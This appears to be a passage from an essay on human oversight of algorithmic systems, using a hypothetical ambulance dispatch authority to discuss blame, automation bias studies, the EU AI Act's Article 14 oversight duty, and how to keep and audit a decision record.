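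At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error, although managers had ignored filters that kept clogging, and the control room's design had misled the operators.

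In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Even so, the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, without ruling out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

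The chair could find herself in the same position. If a contractor shows her three policies and wants a signature within an hour, the minutes will record her as the person who chose, just as they would if she had studied the frontier for a month. An explicit choice even makes it easier to blame the wrong person, because reporters have no one to name when the tradeoff is set by an engineer's hidden weight.

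Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, makes a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. The policies then make faulty algorithms look safe, and front-line staff take the blame for the harm. His evidence is from 2021 or earlier, but one cause he describes doesn't depend on the technology. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

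The best reply to this argument is to specify what the chooser must have before her choice counts. She needs the forecasts and their margins of error, the full frontier, access to the engineers, and enough time to use them, perhaps two weeks. She must also be able to reject every option, a power that is easy to grant only on paper. If the old contract lapses on Monday and no ambulances will run without a new policy, she cannot really refuse. The authority can prevent this by keeping the current dispatch rule in force until members accept a replacement. If somebody withheld any of these things, the minutes should record it, and that person should answer for the result.

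One of Elish's cases suggests that early evidence can keep blame off the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians who ran it mostly escaped blame, partly because they could not see the fault and partly because investigators had been working for months before the story became public. A record of the information and time the chair had will help her most if someone writes it before anything goes wrong.

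Green would rely more on institutions than on individual overseers. Under his proposal, an agency must give a written justification for using an algorithm and evidence that any human oversight works, and the public must be able to review both before the agency adopts the algorithm. Choosing from a frontier fits this proposal well, because a public body can make the choice once, in the open, with time to think. The dispatcher on the night shift doesn't have those advantages and shouldn't take the blame for the authority's policy.

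### Whether people notice a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

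Explanations may not help much. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed which part of an X-ray had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could have been due to chance.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice had errors planted in three of six cases scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice had no planted errors. Because all the doctors had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it reduced their bias toward accepting the AI's advice, but the training clearly didn't remove that bias.

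All three experiments had a right answer, but the choice between B and C doesn't, so the chair can defer to the software in the same way only if it recommends one of them. Still, a forecast can be wrong, and a committee may accept it as readily as the radiologists accepted bad suggestions. The lung committee, for example, trusted a faulty simulation over a sound worry about blood type. Members could write down their own rough estimates before seeing the simulator's, so they notice any large difference. The authority could also test its reviewers by swapping two figures in a draft, and it shouldn't count the review as a safeguard if nobody notices.

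### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include software for dispatching ambulances. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
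- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it after delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance. Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the duty will start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as ambulance dispatch. For systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

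The 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their staff's learning. This could make it harder to find one person who both understands a system and accepts responsibility for it.

Choosing a tradeoff beforehand would probably not satisfy Article 14 by itself. The article concerns oversight while the system is running, and an authority that picked E and then left the software unsupervised would have nobody to reverse a bad dispatch. But the article doesn't require a person to approve every dispatch. The authority could choose E in advance and have a trained duty officer who can override the software or switch to manual dispatch. It is less clear what oversight would be proportionate for a system that acts faster than anyone can intervene,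 and courts haven't been able to rule on the duty because it isn't yet in force.

A service could also comply with Article 14 without returning any tradeoff to human decision-makers. A duty officer could diligently supervise the system while weights set by an engineer determined how the city and the villages shared the ambulances. The article covers the supervision of a running system but doesn't specify who should choose its priorities.

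### The decision record

For the ambulance service, a usable record might look like this, again with invented details.

| Entry | What the authority writes down |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Urban and rural calls reached in time; crews' breaks considered but not scored |
| Constraints | At least 75% of urban and 65% of rural calls; the authority's own standards |
| Model version | Simulator 3.2; country-road speeds based on only 40 trips; policy frozen after training |
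| Frontier | A to E, with forecasts and margins of error; the full file is public |
| Menu | All five policies, in a different random order for each member; no recommendation |
| Questions and answers | Every comparison, with dates and any changes of mind |
| Chooser | The authority's nine members, who voted six to three for E |
| Reasons | Only E meets both standards; the minority preferred C because the villages have no other emergency service |
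| Review date | Twelve months after the start |
| Triggers for reconsideration | Urban calls below 75% or rural calls below 60% in any quarter |

The two triggers differ because the service has far fewer rural calls than urban ones. With about 250 rural calls a quarter, a policy whose true rate is 66 percent would fall below 60 percent by chance in about 2 percent of quarters. With 5,000 urban calls a quarter, a policy whose true rate is 76 percent would fall below 75 percent by chance in about 5 percent of quarters. These figures assume that one late call doesn't make another more likely, so a week of snow could set off a trigger without any fault in the policy. A false alarm means an unnecessary meeting for the authority, but a trigger set too low could leave patients with a failing service for months.

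The authority should publish the record before the policy starts, because people who write down their reasons after an accident can fit them to what happened. It can show individual members' answers only to the auditor, so that nobody avoids changing their mind for fear of press coverage. Dispatchers should also log every time they override the software, since an auditor needs to know whether the service followed the policy.

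### Telling a value judgement from a modelling error

Suppose that in the first year only 58 percent of rural calls are reached in time, and a village newspaper accuses the authority of favouring the city. The auditor reruns the recorded version of the simulator, replacing its assumptions one at a time with what happened.

| Simulation | Rural calls reached in time |
|---|---|
| Original forecast | 66% |
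| With the year's actual calls | 65% |
| With actual calls and actual driving speeds | 59% |
| Actual result | 58% |

The number and location of the calls account for one point and the driving speeds for six. The last point may come from dispatchers' overrides, which the log would show. Replacing the assumptions in another order could change these shares a little, but the speeds are clearly the main cause. The engineers answer for that error, and so do the members if they read that the speeds came from 40 trips and didn't ask for more.

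The auditor must then recompute the frontier with the correct speeds to find out whether the error affected the choice. If no policy now meets both standards, the authority has lost its main reason for choosing E and must decide again, even though its values haven't changed. If the authority would still choose E on the corrected figures, the choice can stand, but the simulator needs repair.

Suppose that the service reached 66 percent of rural calls, as forecast, and the villages still object. The auditor would find no error to correct. The record shows that the authority knew what C offered the villages and that three members voted for it. This is a disagreement about values, which neither the auditor nor the engineer has the right to settle. It should go back to the authority at the review, or to the voters.

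Some disputes that look technical depend on values. Suppose "in time" means 8 minutes in the city and 20 in the countryside. Even if the simulator predicted perfectly how often ambulances meet each target, a villager could still object that rural ambulances get 12 more minutes before they count as late, and more data wouldn't settle that objection. The auditor can have the engineers recompute the frontier with other rural targets, such as 15 minutes. If a different target would lead the authority to a different policy, its members should choose the target as well as the policy.
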